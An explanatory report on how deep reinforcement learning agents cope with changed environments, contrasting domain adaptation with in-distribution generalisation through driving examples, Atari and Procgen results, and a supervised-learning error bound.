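# Domain adaptation in deep reinforcement learning, and how it differs from in-distribution generalisation

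## What can change between the world an agent trains in and the one it meets?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts comes to act in ways that earn more. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and has produced agents that play video games from the raw screen image and others that steer simulated cars and real robots. These agents often fail when the environment differs from the one they trained in, even if a person would hardly notice the difference. Domain adaptation tries to fix this using some knowledge of the new environment. In-distribution generalisation is a more modest aim, because the agent only has to handle new cases that arise in the same way as those it trained on.

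### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

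A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, and the return is their discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a hundred steps take ten seconds, so a policy driving a car can raise its return by slowing down now for a bend ten seconds ahead. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

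Real agents seldom receive the state itself. For a car on a road, the state includes its speed, the position of every other vehicle and the grip of the surface. A lorry may hide a cyclist from the car's camera, and no single frame shows speed. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding an observation process p(o | s), the probability of observation o in state s. To make up for the missing information, designers give the agent a memory or more sensors. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2021), for example, supplies the simulated car's current speed along with the camera image.

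A policy for noughts and crosses can be a table with one row per state. A table won't work for camera images, because even a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 256 to the power 7,056 possible values, and the agent will almost never receive the same one twice. A neural network replaces the table, and training adjusts the network's weights so that experience with one image also changes the response to similar images. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an end-to-end deep reinforcement learning system always returns an action, even in situations entirely unlike its training.

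The network can be treated as two parts. An encoder compresses the image into a latent vector, a short list of numbers (perhaps a few dozen in place of thousands of pixel values), and a second part turns that vector into an action. The numbers are called latent because nobody measures or labels them directly; training determines what each one represents. In driving, a good encoder would capture the curve of the road, the car's position in its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and would leave out the shape of the clouds. If z = f(o) is the latent vector for observation o, the agent's behaviour is π(a | z), and it can go wrong because f encodes the observation incorrectly or because π maps a correctly encoded observation to the wrong action.

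Training such a network takes a great deal of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) study agents with 200 million frames of training on each Atari game, or more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's sixty frames a second. Nobody can let a real car crash repeatedly during that much training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Cross-Domain Policy Transfer for Embodied Agents* (2024) gives cost and safety as the reasons researchers gather data in simulators and laboratories instead, and adds that even high-fidelity simulators miss fine physical detail.

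An agent usually trains in one environment, or set of environments, called the source domain, and then has to perform in a changed environment, called the target domain. Farhadi, Mirzarezaee and colleagues (2024) write in *Domain adaptation in reinforcement learning* that performance can drop significantly when data in the target domain differ significantly from data in the source domain. How to repair the drop depends on which part of the decision problem has changed.

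### One car, three changes

Suppose a car learns in a simulator to reach a destination quickly without crashing, always on a dry road in sunshine. Write Q(s, a) for the highest expected return still available after action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. On the right-hand side stand the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor. The camera appears nowhere, and most of what follows comes from that.

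An observation shift changes what the agent sees but not how the world behaves, as when rain dims and streaks a car's camera image without reducing the tyres' grip. The Q values stay the same, so the old best policy is still best once the car can recognise the situation. The policy fails because the encoder turns a rainy image into a latent vector that never occurred in training, and the second half of the network responds to it arbitrarily. A repair has to make the encoder map rainy and sunny views of the same bend to the same latent vector. But if the rain is so heavy that the car ahead vanishes from the image, no encoder can recover it from that frame, and the best policy is to slow down. The old policy therefore stays best only while the observations, perhaps several in a row, still contain the information it needs.

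If the weather is sunny again but the road is icy, the agent faces a dynamics shift, in which the same pressure on the brake in the same position leads to a different next state. A car with locked wheels stops in roughly v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, that gives about 12 metres for a μ of 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and about 98 metres for a μ of 0.1 on ice. A policy that brakes 20 metres before the junction therefore works very well in the source domain but causes a collision in the target domain. Telling the car that the road is icy does not help unless it also has a policy for ice. It may have one if friction varied during training (a parameter like this, fixed for the length of an episode, is called a context). A change in dynamics does not always require a new policy, because the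 best policy changes only in states where the ranking of the actions changes. With 200 metres of clear road, for example, the old braking point may still work.

In the last change, the road is dry and sunny again, and only the reward changes, because the passengers now care more about comfort than speed. Suppose a trip loses one point per second and c points per hard braking, with no discounting. A fast driving style takes 60 seconds with five hard brakings, and a smooth style takes 70 seconds with none. The smooth style always scores −70, while the fast style scores −65 at c = 1 and −80 at c = 4, so the smooth style becomes the better choice when c rises from 1 to 4. The car still recognises every situation and correctly predicts what each action will do, but its old policy is now wrong. Here too, the effect depends on the size and form of the change. For example, doubling every reward is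 technically a reward shift, but it leaves the ranking of actions, and therefore the best policy, unchanged.

### When rain changes the grip as well

Real rain changes both what the camera records and how the car moves. Xing and colleagues use sunny and rainy driving as their standard example of a source and a target domain. They assume that the two domains share their actions, have approximately the same dynamics and rewards, and differ in what the camera records. Their reason for treating the dynamics as similar is that traffic and driving control govern how the car moves in either weather. That may be close enough for drizzle, but on a thoroughly wet road, with a μ of 0.5, the stopping distance in the calculation above grows from 12 metres to about 20.

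Weather can change both what an agent sees and how its actions affect the world. Xing and colleagues count weather among the domain-specific features, which their encoder is meant to separate out and discard, so that a sunny bend and a rainy bend receive the same code. This is appropriate if rain changes only the image, but if rain also reduces grip, the encoder discards the car's earliest evidence that it should brake sooner. The policy then has to brake the same way on wet and dry roads until the tyres begin to slip. To avoid this, the encoder would have to preserve information about whether the road is wet while discarding the other visual differences between the two bends.

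On a real road, rain changes both the images the car receives and the physics of driving. In a simulator, an engineer can test these changes separately by combining rainy images with dry-road physics, then sunny images with wet-road physics, and seeing which combination makes the car fail.

### Sorting the changes more finely

The survey of cross-domain transfer classifies these changes differently, into appearance gaps (colours, lighting, textures), viewpoint gaps (camera position), dynamics gaps and morphology gaps (the robot's body). Appearance and viewpoint gaps are both observation shifts. Unlike the changes in the driving example, a morphology gap can alter the set of actions. A robot with an extra limb has a different set of actions, and a policy for the old body may have no output for the new joint. The survey has no separate category for a changed reward.

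Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the way one step of experience comes about. A state arises, the agent receives an observation of it, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a next state, and a reward follows. The joint probability of all this is a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

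They define a distribution shift as a change in at least one factor. At first sight, weather, ice and comfort correspond to the second, fourth and fifth factors, respectively. The other two factors are where the agent starts and how it chooses actions.

The paper's first version, from June 2026, also sorted the five factors by cause. It classed state distribution, dynamics and reward as external, because the environment determines them, and observation and policy as internal to the agent. The split drew attention to a peculiarity of reinforcement learning, which is that an agent acts differently as it learns and so reaches different states. For example, a car that has learned to corner fast skids in ways it never did as a slow beginner on the same road. But the scheme also classed sensor noise and a moved camera as internal, which fits poorly with the idea of changing behaviour. The revised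 version drops the split and no longer counts the agent's own learning as a shift. The policy factor now covers only how the policy is implemented, for instance when engineers run a trained network with more coarsely rounded numbers on a small onboard chip.

The revision classifies changes by which of the five components they affect and when they happen, instead of by cause as before. A change may occur between training and use, during learning, or both.

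In their revision, Wibowo and colleagues class rain as a shift in the initial state if it is part of the scene when an episode begins and the camera works as before. They count only a change in the sensing itself, such as a displaced field of view, as an observation shift. The distinction is coherent, but a policy that takes pixels as input faces the same difficulty in either case, because a familiar road situation produces an unfamiliar image. Xing and colleagues define observation shift more broadly, to include any case where equivalent situations produce different observations. Their definition suits the question of which policies can keep working after the change.

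Wibowo and colleagues tested whether it matters which component changes, using a gridworld, a small simulated map on which an agent walks to a target past obstacles. They trained agents for 250 episodes, changed one component, and let learning continue for another 150. An agent using DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes shortly before the change. Its average over the episodes that followed was 44 per cent when its field of view was displaced by one cell in each direction, and 80 per cent when the obstacles began to move. An agent using PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, did worse with the moving obstacles. Its success rate went from 73 per cent to 46 with moving obstacles and to 76 with the displaced view. These are means of five runs that varied widely, in a toy environment, so they are weak evidence about which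 algorithm is more robust in general. They are, however, evidence against reporting robustness as a single number. The paper acknowledges that outside such experiments, an operator may see only that performance has fallen, with no direct sign of which component changed.

### The Breakout agents

*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration that small visual changes can make a trained agent fail. Gamrian and Goldberg trained an agent on Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, until it scored 302 points after 43 million frames. They then changed the image without changing how the game worked. The agent scored 3 points when a single brick-sized rectangle was added to the background, 0 with a square that jumped between three positions, 2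 with green lines and 0 with diagonal lines.

Gamrian and Goldberg tried the standard remedy, further training on the altered game. They reused the old network in several ways, training each for 60 million frames, but the best took as long as training from scratch and some did worse. With the added rectangle, fresh networks reliably passed 300 points while the reused ones struggled to pass 200. This is negative transfer, in which earlier training lowers performance in the target domain. The original policy could still play Breakout when a second network, trained on images from both versions, redrew each frame in the original style, and it then scored 300 or more on all four variants. These variants correspond to the weather case in the driving example. The same paper reports an agent for the racing game Road Fighter that learned the first level and scored 0 on each of the later ones.

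Those agents are now old, but more recent tests have found the same weakness. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, and concentrated on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a motorway, all the cars stand still. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents they tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, while human volunteers with 10 to 15 minutes of practice improved on 13 of the 15. These losses are relative to IMPALA's performance on the original games, and it still averaged above the expert human score across the altered ones. Most of the algorithms in the comparison also date from before 2020. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were insensitive to colour changes, but still performed much worse after most changes to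 the gameplay.

Their Pong example shows why a change can hurt performance even when the ideal policy would still work. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that trained agents rely on that clue. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before and the screen looks the same, but performance drops because the agents had learned to use the opponent's position to help them return the ball.

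## How does domain adaptation differ from in-distribution generalisation?

The Breakout and Pong agents trained on one version of a game and were then tested on another. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much Atari research instead tested each policy in exactly the environment it had trained in. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, this would amount to scoring the program on its own training data, so researchers hold back some examples for testing. Reinforcement learning researchers can similarly hold back whole environments, training on some and testing on others. The meaning of the test score then depends on how the training and test environments relate, and on what information the learner had about the test environments beforehand.

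### A family of decision problems

A contextual Markov decision process is a collection of Markov decision processes, one for each value of a context c. The context might be the random seed that generates a video-game level, or the friction coefficient of a road. The environment samples c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can affect the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the observations, but not the set of actions. A single context could therefore include the weather, ice on the road and how much passengers value comfort.

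Write M for the whole family, M_c for the member with context c, and R(π, M_c) for the expected return of policy π in that member. The expected return over the family is the average

R(π, M) = E_{c∼p(c)} [ R(π, M_c) ].

A researcher then chooses a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. M|C_train is the family restricted to the training contexts, with p(c) rescaled so that their probabilities add up to 1. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, the context is a level's seed. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 fixed levels and tests it on the full distribution of levels.

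The designer decides whether the agent can observe the context c. For example, a car could receive a friction reading as an input, or it could have to infer the friction from how the tyres respond. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which direct access to the context did not always help.

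### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test).

A policy can have a small gap between its training and test scores and still be useless. Suppose the car from the earlier example loses one point per second and the simulator stops every episode after 300 seconds. A policy that averages −65 on the training roads and −75 on the test roads has a gap of 10. A car that never leaves its parking space scores −300 on every road, so its gap is 0. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about a policy that acts at random. The gap can also be negative if the test roads are easier than the training roads, and it means little if rewards are on different scales in the two sets.

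The gap between training and test returns may still help in choosing an algorithm. Kirk and colleagues imagine an algorithm A with a higher test return than algorithm B but a much larger gap. Someone choosing between them for a new setting might still prefer B, because its performance there is less likely to fall far below its training performance. This assumes that a small gap on the benchmark predicts a small gap elsewhere, which is itself a claim about generalisation. A method can also shrink the gap by doing worse in training. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing test returns first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break a tie.

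### Two separate questions

These formulas do not specify how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. Both may come from the same distribution, as in Procgen, or from different ones, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real kitchen. The formulas also do not specify what data from the target domain the learner may use before the test. Discussions of "generalisation" often conflate these two questions, although their answers can vary independently.

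| Problem | Do test contexts come from the training distribution? | Target data the learner may use | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution generalisation | Yes | None | Train on random wet and dry roads, then drive on a new road from the same generator |
| Domain generalisation | No | None | Train on the same roads, then drive on ice |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | No | Observations only | As above, with a folder of camera images from icy roads |
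| Domain adaptation with target transitions | No | Transitions, with or without their rewards | As above, with a log of a car driving on ice |

Domain generalisation and domain adaptation can involve the same change in environment between training and testing, but they differ in the data available to the learner. In-distribution generalisation involves no such change, so extra data from its test distribution would just be more training data.

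### One road at 0.7 and two at 0.1

Suppose a simulator draws the friction coefficient μ uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0 at the start of each episode, and the agent trains on 200 roads drawn this way. By the formula for locked wheels, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour stops in about 20 metres when μ is 0.5, the most slippery case, and about 10 metres when μ is 1.0.

Testing the policy on a new road with friction μ = 0.7, drawn from the training distribution, measures in-distribution generalisation. Probably none of the 200 training roads had exactly this friction, but the nearest typically differs from it by about 0.001. The car needs 14 metres to stop, and it trained on roads that required slightly more and slightly less. A policy can still fail this test, for example by memorising where to brake on each training road.

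At μ = 0.1 the car needs 98 metres to stop, about five times the longest distance it needed in training. No training road rewarded it for braking that early, so its behaviour on ice is a by-product of fitting roads with μ between 0.5 and 1.0. A policy with memory has a slightly better chance, because it might detect how little the car slows under braking and adjust. Kirk and colleagues allow this kind of adjustment in zero-shot generalisation as long as it happens within a single test episode. But the policy learned to make that adjustment only on roads with five to ten times as much grip.

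In the last case, the road is the same, with μ = 0.1, but the learner has 5,000 logged transitions from it and can use them to find out how it differs from the training roads. At a tenth of a second per step, the log covers a little over eight minutes of driving. Hard braking slows the car by about 0.1 metres per second in each step at μ = 0.1, and by at least 0.5 at any of the training values. A few braking transitions are therefore enough to identify the friction, if the speed measurements are reasonably clean. An engineer can then set the simulator to 0.1 and train the policy there for as long as necessary.

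If the driver never braked or cornered hard, the 5,000 logged transitions may fit friction values of 0.1 and 0.7 equally well. Similarly, the learner could use 5,000 photographs to recognise an icy road but not to measure how far the car slides. The repair also relies on the change being a single number that the engineer can set in the simulator, so scattered patches of ice would take more work.

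### Adding a second factor

When only one factor varies, a new value lies either inside the training range or outside it. A second factor allows a less obvious case. Suppose the second factor is visibility, the greatest distance at which the camera can detect an obstacle. On half the training roads, visibility is 100 metres and friction varies from 0.5 to 1.0. On the other half, friction is 1.0 and visibility varies from 15 to 100 metres.

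Kirk and colleagues call a test interpolation if its context lies within the set covered in training, such as a friction of 0.7 with 100 metres of visibility. A friction of 0.5 with 15 metres of visibility is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but not on the two together. In extrapolation, at least one factor lies outside its training range, such as a road friction of 0.1.

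Values seen separately in training can create a new problem when combined. On every training road, a car at 50 kilometres an hour can stop within the distance it can see. On some of these roads it needs at most 20 metres to stop and can see 100, and on the others it needs 10 metres and can see at least 15. On the combined road it needs 20 metres but can see only 15, so even with instant reactions it has to slow to about 44 kilometres an hour, which no training road required.

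Kirk and colleagues' own example uses friction and gravity in the same arrangement. In every training context, one factor is 1 and the other is between 0.5 and 1. They describe combinatorial interpolation both as a new combination of values seen separately and as a point inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). These descriptions don't quite agree, because the training contexts form an L when plotted, and the convex hull of that L is a triangle that leaves out the point where both factors equal 0.5. Kirk and colleagues list that point as combinatorial interpolation, so the first description fits their example and the second doesn't.

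Such a pair is out of distribution by either description, because the training process never produces it. The same can happen with a single factor. If training covers frictions from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1.0, a friction of 0.75 lies between familiar values, but training can never produce it, so interpolation isn't always in-distribution.

Kirk and colleagues expect these tests to be easiest when they use new values between known ones on an ordered scale, such as friction. Unseen combinations involving unordered categories, such as types of object, should be harder, followed by values beyond the end of an ordered scale. Entirely new categories should be hardest. They based this ranking on reasoning, not measurements, and the fog example suggests that the details of a task could change the order.

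Not every benchmark lets researchers make these distinctions. If one seed generates a whole level, the researcher can choose how many levels to train on but cannot reserve a particular kind, such as all the slippery ones, for testing. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated levels with factors that the researcher can set directly. They catalogued 55 environments, of which 42 vary the states an agent meets, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Most vary several of these at once, so when an agent does badly, it is often hard to tell which kind of change it failed to handle. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone.

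### What does "zero-shot" count?

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot generalisation as performance on new environment instances without additional training in them or data from them, so they exclude domain adaptation from their survey. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts their problem definition and describes it as testing without a fine-tuning or adaptation period.

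Xing and colleagues use "zero-shot" differently from Kirk and colleagues. They describe their driving agent as capable of zero-shot policy transfer because its policy was not trained in the target domains, which were four versions of a simple racing game. However, its encoder was trained on 100,000 images from each of those domains, and Kirk and colleagues also count the use of target data. In the terms of the table, this is unsupervised domain adaptation. Xing and colleagues also tested the agent in two further variants of the game that neither the encoder nor the policy was trained on, and that part of the experiment is domain generalisation.

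The confusion goes back to the origin of the phrase "zero-shot policy transfer", which Kirk and colleagues took from earlier papers, including *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017). *DARLA* presents its agent as a solution to domain adaptation and states that the agent needs no target-domain data to learn its representation. That statement is correct for the robot arm, because the encoder trained only on simulated images before the policy controlled a real arm.

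Their other test, in a three-dimensional game, is less clear-cut. The agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room and then had to do the same in a pink one. However, Higgins and colleagues had trained its encoder on images of every type of object in every room, so that it would not learn to link particular objects with particular rooms. The images carried no rewards, and the policy had never been trained on cans in a pink room, but the encoder had. The test would have been harder if the encoder's training images had left out that combination.

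Conversely, some researchers use "domain adaptation" for what this report calls domain generalisation. Hearn, Jayanthi and Ha (2022), in *Unified State Representation Learning under Data Augmentation*, report better "domain adaptation performance" on target domains that their agent had not seen.

Kirk and colleagues give two good reasons to study the strict problem: even a policy that keeps learning after deployment has to behave reasonably at the start, and a policy that never changes needs auditing only once. They also concede that some target data will probably be available in practice, and they mention unlabelled data as one way to relax their rule. Either meaning of "zero-shot" is workable, but a score obtained with 400,000 target images is not comparable with one obtained with none. A paper can make this difference clear by stating separately whether the policy trained in the target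 domain and what data, if any, came from that domain.

### A bound from supervised learning

A theorem about classifiers helps to explain why a change of domain is a different problem from a shortage of training cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that gives each input a label of 0 or 1. Its source error ε_S(h) is the probability that it mislabels an input from the source domain, and its target error ε_T(h) is the same for the target domain. For every classifier h in a chosen class H,

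ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves. If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.19.

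The bound comes from adding three inequalities. First, h is wrong on a target input only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so its target error is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. Second, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most ½ d(S, T). Third, h and h* disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

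A learner can estimate the divergence without any labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a separate classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the further apart the domains are. Estimating λ does require target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them to do it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the non-estimable term. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a cross-domain error, which is the smaller of the source's true labelling rule's error on target inputs and the target's rule's error on source inputs. This avoids the search for a best joint classifier, but both errors still depend on the target's labelling rule.

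A learner sees a finite number of examples, so its error on them differs somewhat from its true error. The standard bound on this difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples cuts it about in half. When training and test examples come from one distribution, sampling is the only source of the difference. More source data does not reduce the divergence or λ, however. In the driving example, training on 10,000 frictions between 0.5 and 1.0 instead of 200 would give a better picture of that range, but 0.1 would be just as far outside it.

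Source data can even be unhelpful when a learner has enough labelled target examples. Ben-David and colleagues also study a learner that has some of these examples and chooses how much weight to give them relative to the source examples. Using values chosen to resemble classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they calculate that beyond about 3,130 target examples, the error bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, no matter how much there is. They had too little data for the bound to give meaningful error figures, but in their experiments the measured errors varied with the weighting in much the same way as the bound.

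### From labels to actions

The 5,000 logged transitions from the icy road can't properly be compared with that threshold, because the theorem assumes independent examples with correct labels. Consecutive moments of a drive are nearly identical, and the logged action is the one the driver took, which may not have been the best.

The bound is also harder to apply to sequential decisions, because a policy's actions, unlike a classifier's predictions, help determine its next input. A cautious driver and a fast one will collect different images on the same road, so a divergence measured on one driver's data may not apply to the other's. Mistakes can also accumulate, so a policy with a small error rate per decision can still have a terrible return. For example, a policy with an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous action at every step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such action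 in 100 steps.

Separating divergence from joint error is still useful if we treat the best action in each situation as its label. When rain changes only the image and hides no information the car needs, one policy can be right in both kinds of weather. The joint error λ is then small, and the difficulty comes from the divergence, which aligning the two views can reduce.

A reward shift can produce the opposite case. Suppose the car receives the same images as before, but its passengers now prefer comfort, which changes the best action in 20 per cent of situations. The divergence is zero because the images already match, so aligning them cannot help. In each of those situations, a policy that cannot tell which passengers it is carrying must be wrong in at least one domain, so λ is at least 0.2. Ice that looks like dry asphalt creates the same problem by changing the dynamics. To act differently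 in the two domains, the policy needs another input, such as a friction reading or a statement of what the passengers want.

Alignment can also raise λ. An encoder that returns the same vector for every image reduces the divergence to zero but gives the policy no information about what the image shows. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a less extreme case from image classification, in which the best joint error was much higher on features from a network trained to make two domains indistinguishable than on features from a standard pre-trained network. Similarly, when rain reduces grip, a driving encoder that discards all signs of a wet road reduces the divergence but removes information the policy needs.

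## How well do agents handle new contexts from the training distribution, and does that skill carry further?

Measuring in-distribution generalisation requires many training contexts and separate test contexts from the same source. Computer-generated game levels provide both with little effort. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used them in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new levels as well as the ones it trained on.

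### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin gives a reward. A random seed determines the whole level. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number and size of the sections and the frequency of obstacles.

Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on unlimited levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, then played new levels from the same generator without further training. The experiment used two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a larger one from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

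| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents solved almost every level they had trained on and failed a third of the new ones. The larger network's generalisation gap fell from 33 percentage points at 100 levels to 19 at 500 and almost nothing at 16,000. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100, although the paper describes the larger one as better at test time for every training set. The larger network's advantage was 10 points at 500 levels and 18 at 4,000, so the extra capacity helped only once the training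 levels were varied enough.

The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it and has to remember the rest, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99 per cent on those mazes but 87 per cent on new ones. The gap closed with 128,000 training mazes.

### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games, which include a version of CoinRun (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

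In many of the games, training scores rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size. This is surprising, because a larger set is harder to memorise, and training scores in supervised learning commonly fall as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help the agent with hard ones. A larger set contains more levels of every difficulty, which can help an agent that generalises among its training levels.

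They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, starting every episode at the first level and moving on only after a success. This resembles ordinary Atari training. The agents became competent at the first several levels and their scores suggested steady progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

For routine comparisons, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels on the hard setting and 200 on the easy one. They chose 500 because agents are just beginning to generalise at about that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. A Procgen score therefore measures how much an agent learns from a deliberately small set of levels. The CoinRun figures show that the same kind of agent can do far better with more levels.

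### Getting more out of the same levels

When no more levels are available, researchers can try to reduce how much the network memorises those it has. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested several methods with 500 CoinRun levels. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which makes the network less likely to fit details that matter in only a few levels. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, so that no response can depend on a single unit. Both reduced the gap between training and test scores, though dropout reduced it less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch of images, also raised test scores.

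Image augmentation changes the training images in ways that should not alter the best action. In experiments on CoinRun, researchers covered random rectangles of each image with random colours. If the network has learned to jump whenever a particular cloud appears, a rectangle will sometimes hide the cloud without changing the correct action, so training weakens the association. But a badly chosen change can remove information the agent needs. A rectangle can cover a moving enemy, and in a game where colour distinguishes friends from enemies, random recolouring would teach the agent to ignore colour.

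Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. Another kept the policy from becoming too certain by increasing the bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2 regularisation, so the comparison is not quite even. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation gave only slightly better test scores than the best of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that all three address similar causes.

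Larger networks also help. On Procgen, doubling and then quadrupling the channels in each layer, which multiplies the number of weights by roughly four and sixteen, sped up learning and raised test scores after training on 500 levels. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) also studies the effect of scale.

Another approach, *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021), changes how often the agent practises each level. It scores each level by how wrong the agent's value predictions were on its last visit, and replays levels with large errors more often because the agent can probably still learn from them. Errors tend to be smaller on levels that the agent has mastered or cannot yet make sense of. The method also revisits levels it has not sampled for a long time, since their scores may be out of date.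 This produces a curriculum without difficulty labels.

### Not knowing which environment this is

Regularisation and augmentation come from supervised learning and treat poor generalisation as overfitting. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has a further problem, because an agent trained on a few contexts is uncertain which environment it is in when it meets a new one. The best policy under that uncertainty may differ from the best policy for any environment it trained in.

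Suppose every level has two doors and a picture on the wall showing which door hides the exit. The agent loses one point each time it opens the wrong door, and nothing else changes. The episode ends when the agent opens the right door or has opened the wrong one 20 times. After training on 200 levels, the agent has learned the right door for each of the 200 pictures, so it opens that door immediately and scores 0.

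When the agent sees a new picture, its experience gives it a 50% chance of choosing the right door. A policy that always gives the same response to the same picture scores 0 if its guess is right and −20 if it is wrong, an average of −10. A policy that chooses a door at random on each attempt makes one mistake on average and scores about −1. A policy with memory, which switches doors after a failure, averages −0.5. Random choice also scores about −1 on the training levels, so training favours the policy that always gives the same response, even though it does worst on new pictures. Training doesn't reward switching after a failure either, because an agent that knows every answer never fails.

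Ordinary training maximises the average return over C_train. According to Ghosh and colleagues, an agent that has to face new contexts should instead maximise

E_{M∼p(M | D)} [ R(π, M) ],

where D is the training experience and p(M | D) is the probability that the environment is M, given that experience. The identity of the environment then acts as a hidden part of the state. Even a game that shows everything on the screen becomes a partially observable problem, because the agent has not learned what everything on the screen implies. They call this an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process, "epistemic" meaning that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would disappear with enough contexts.

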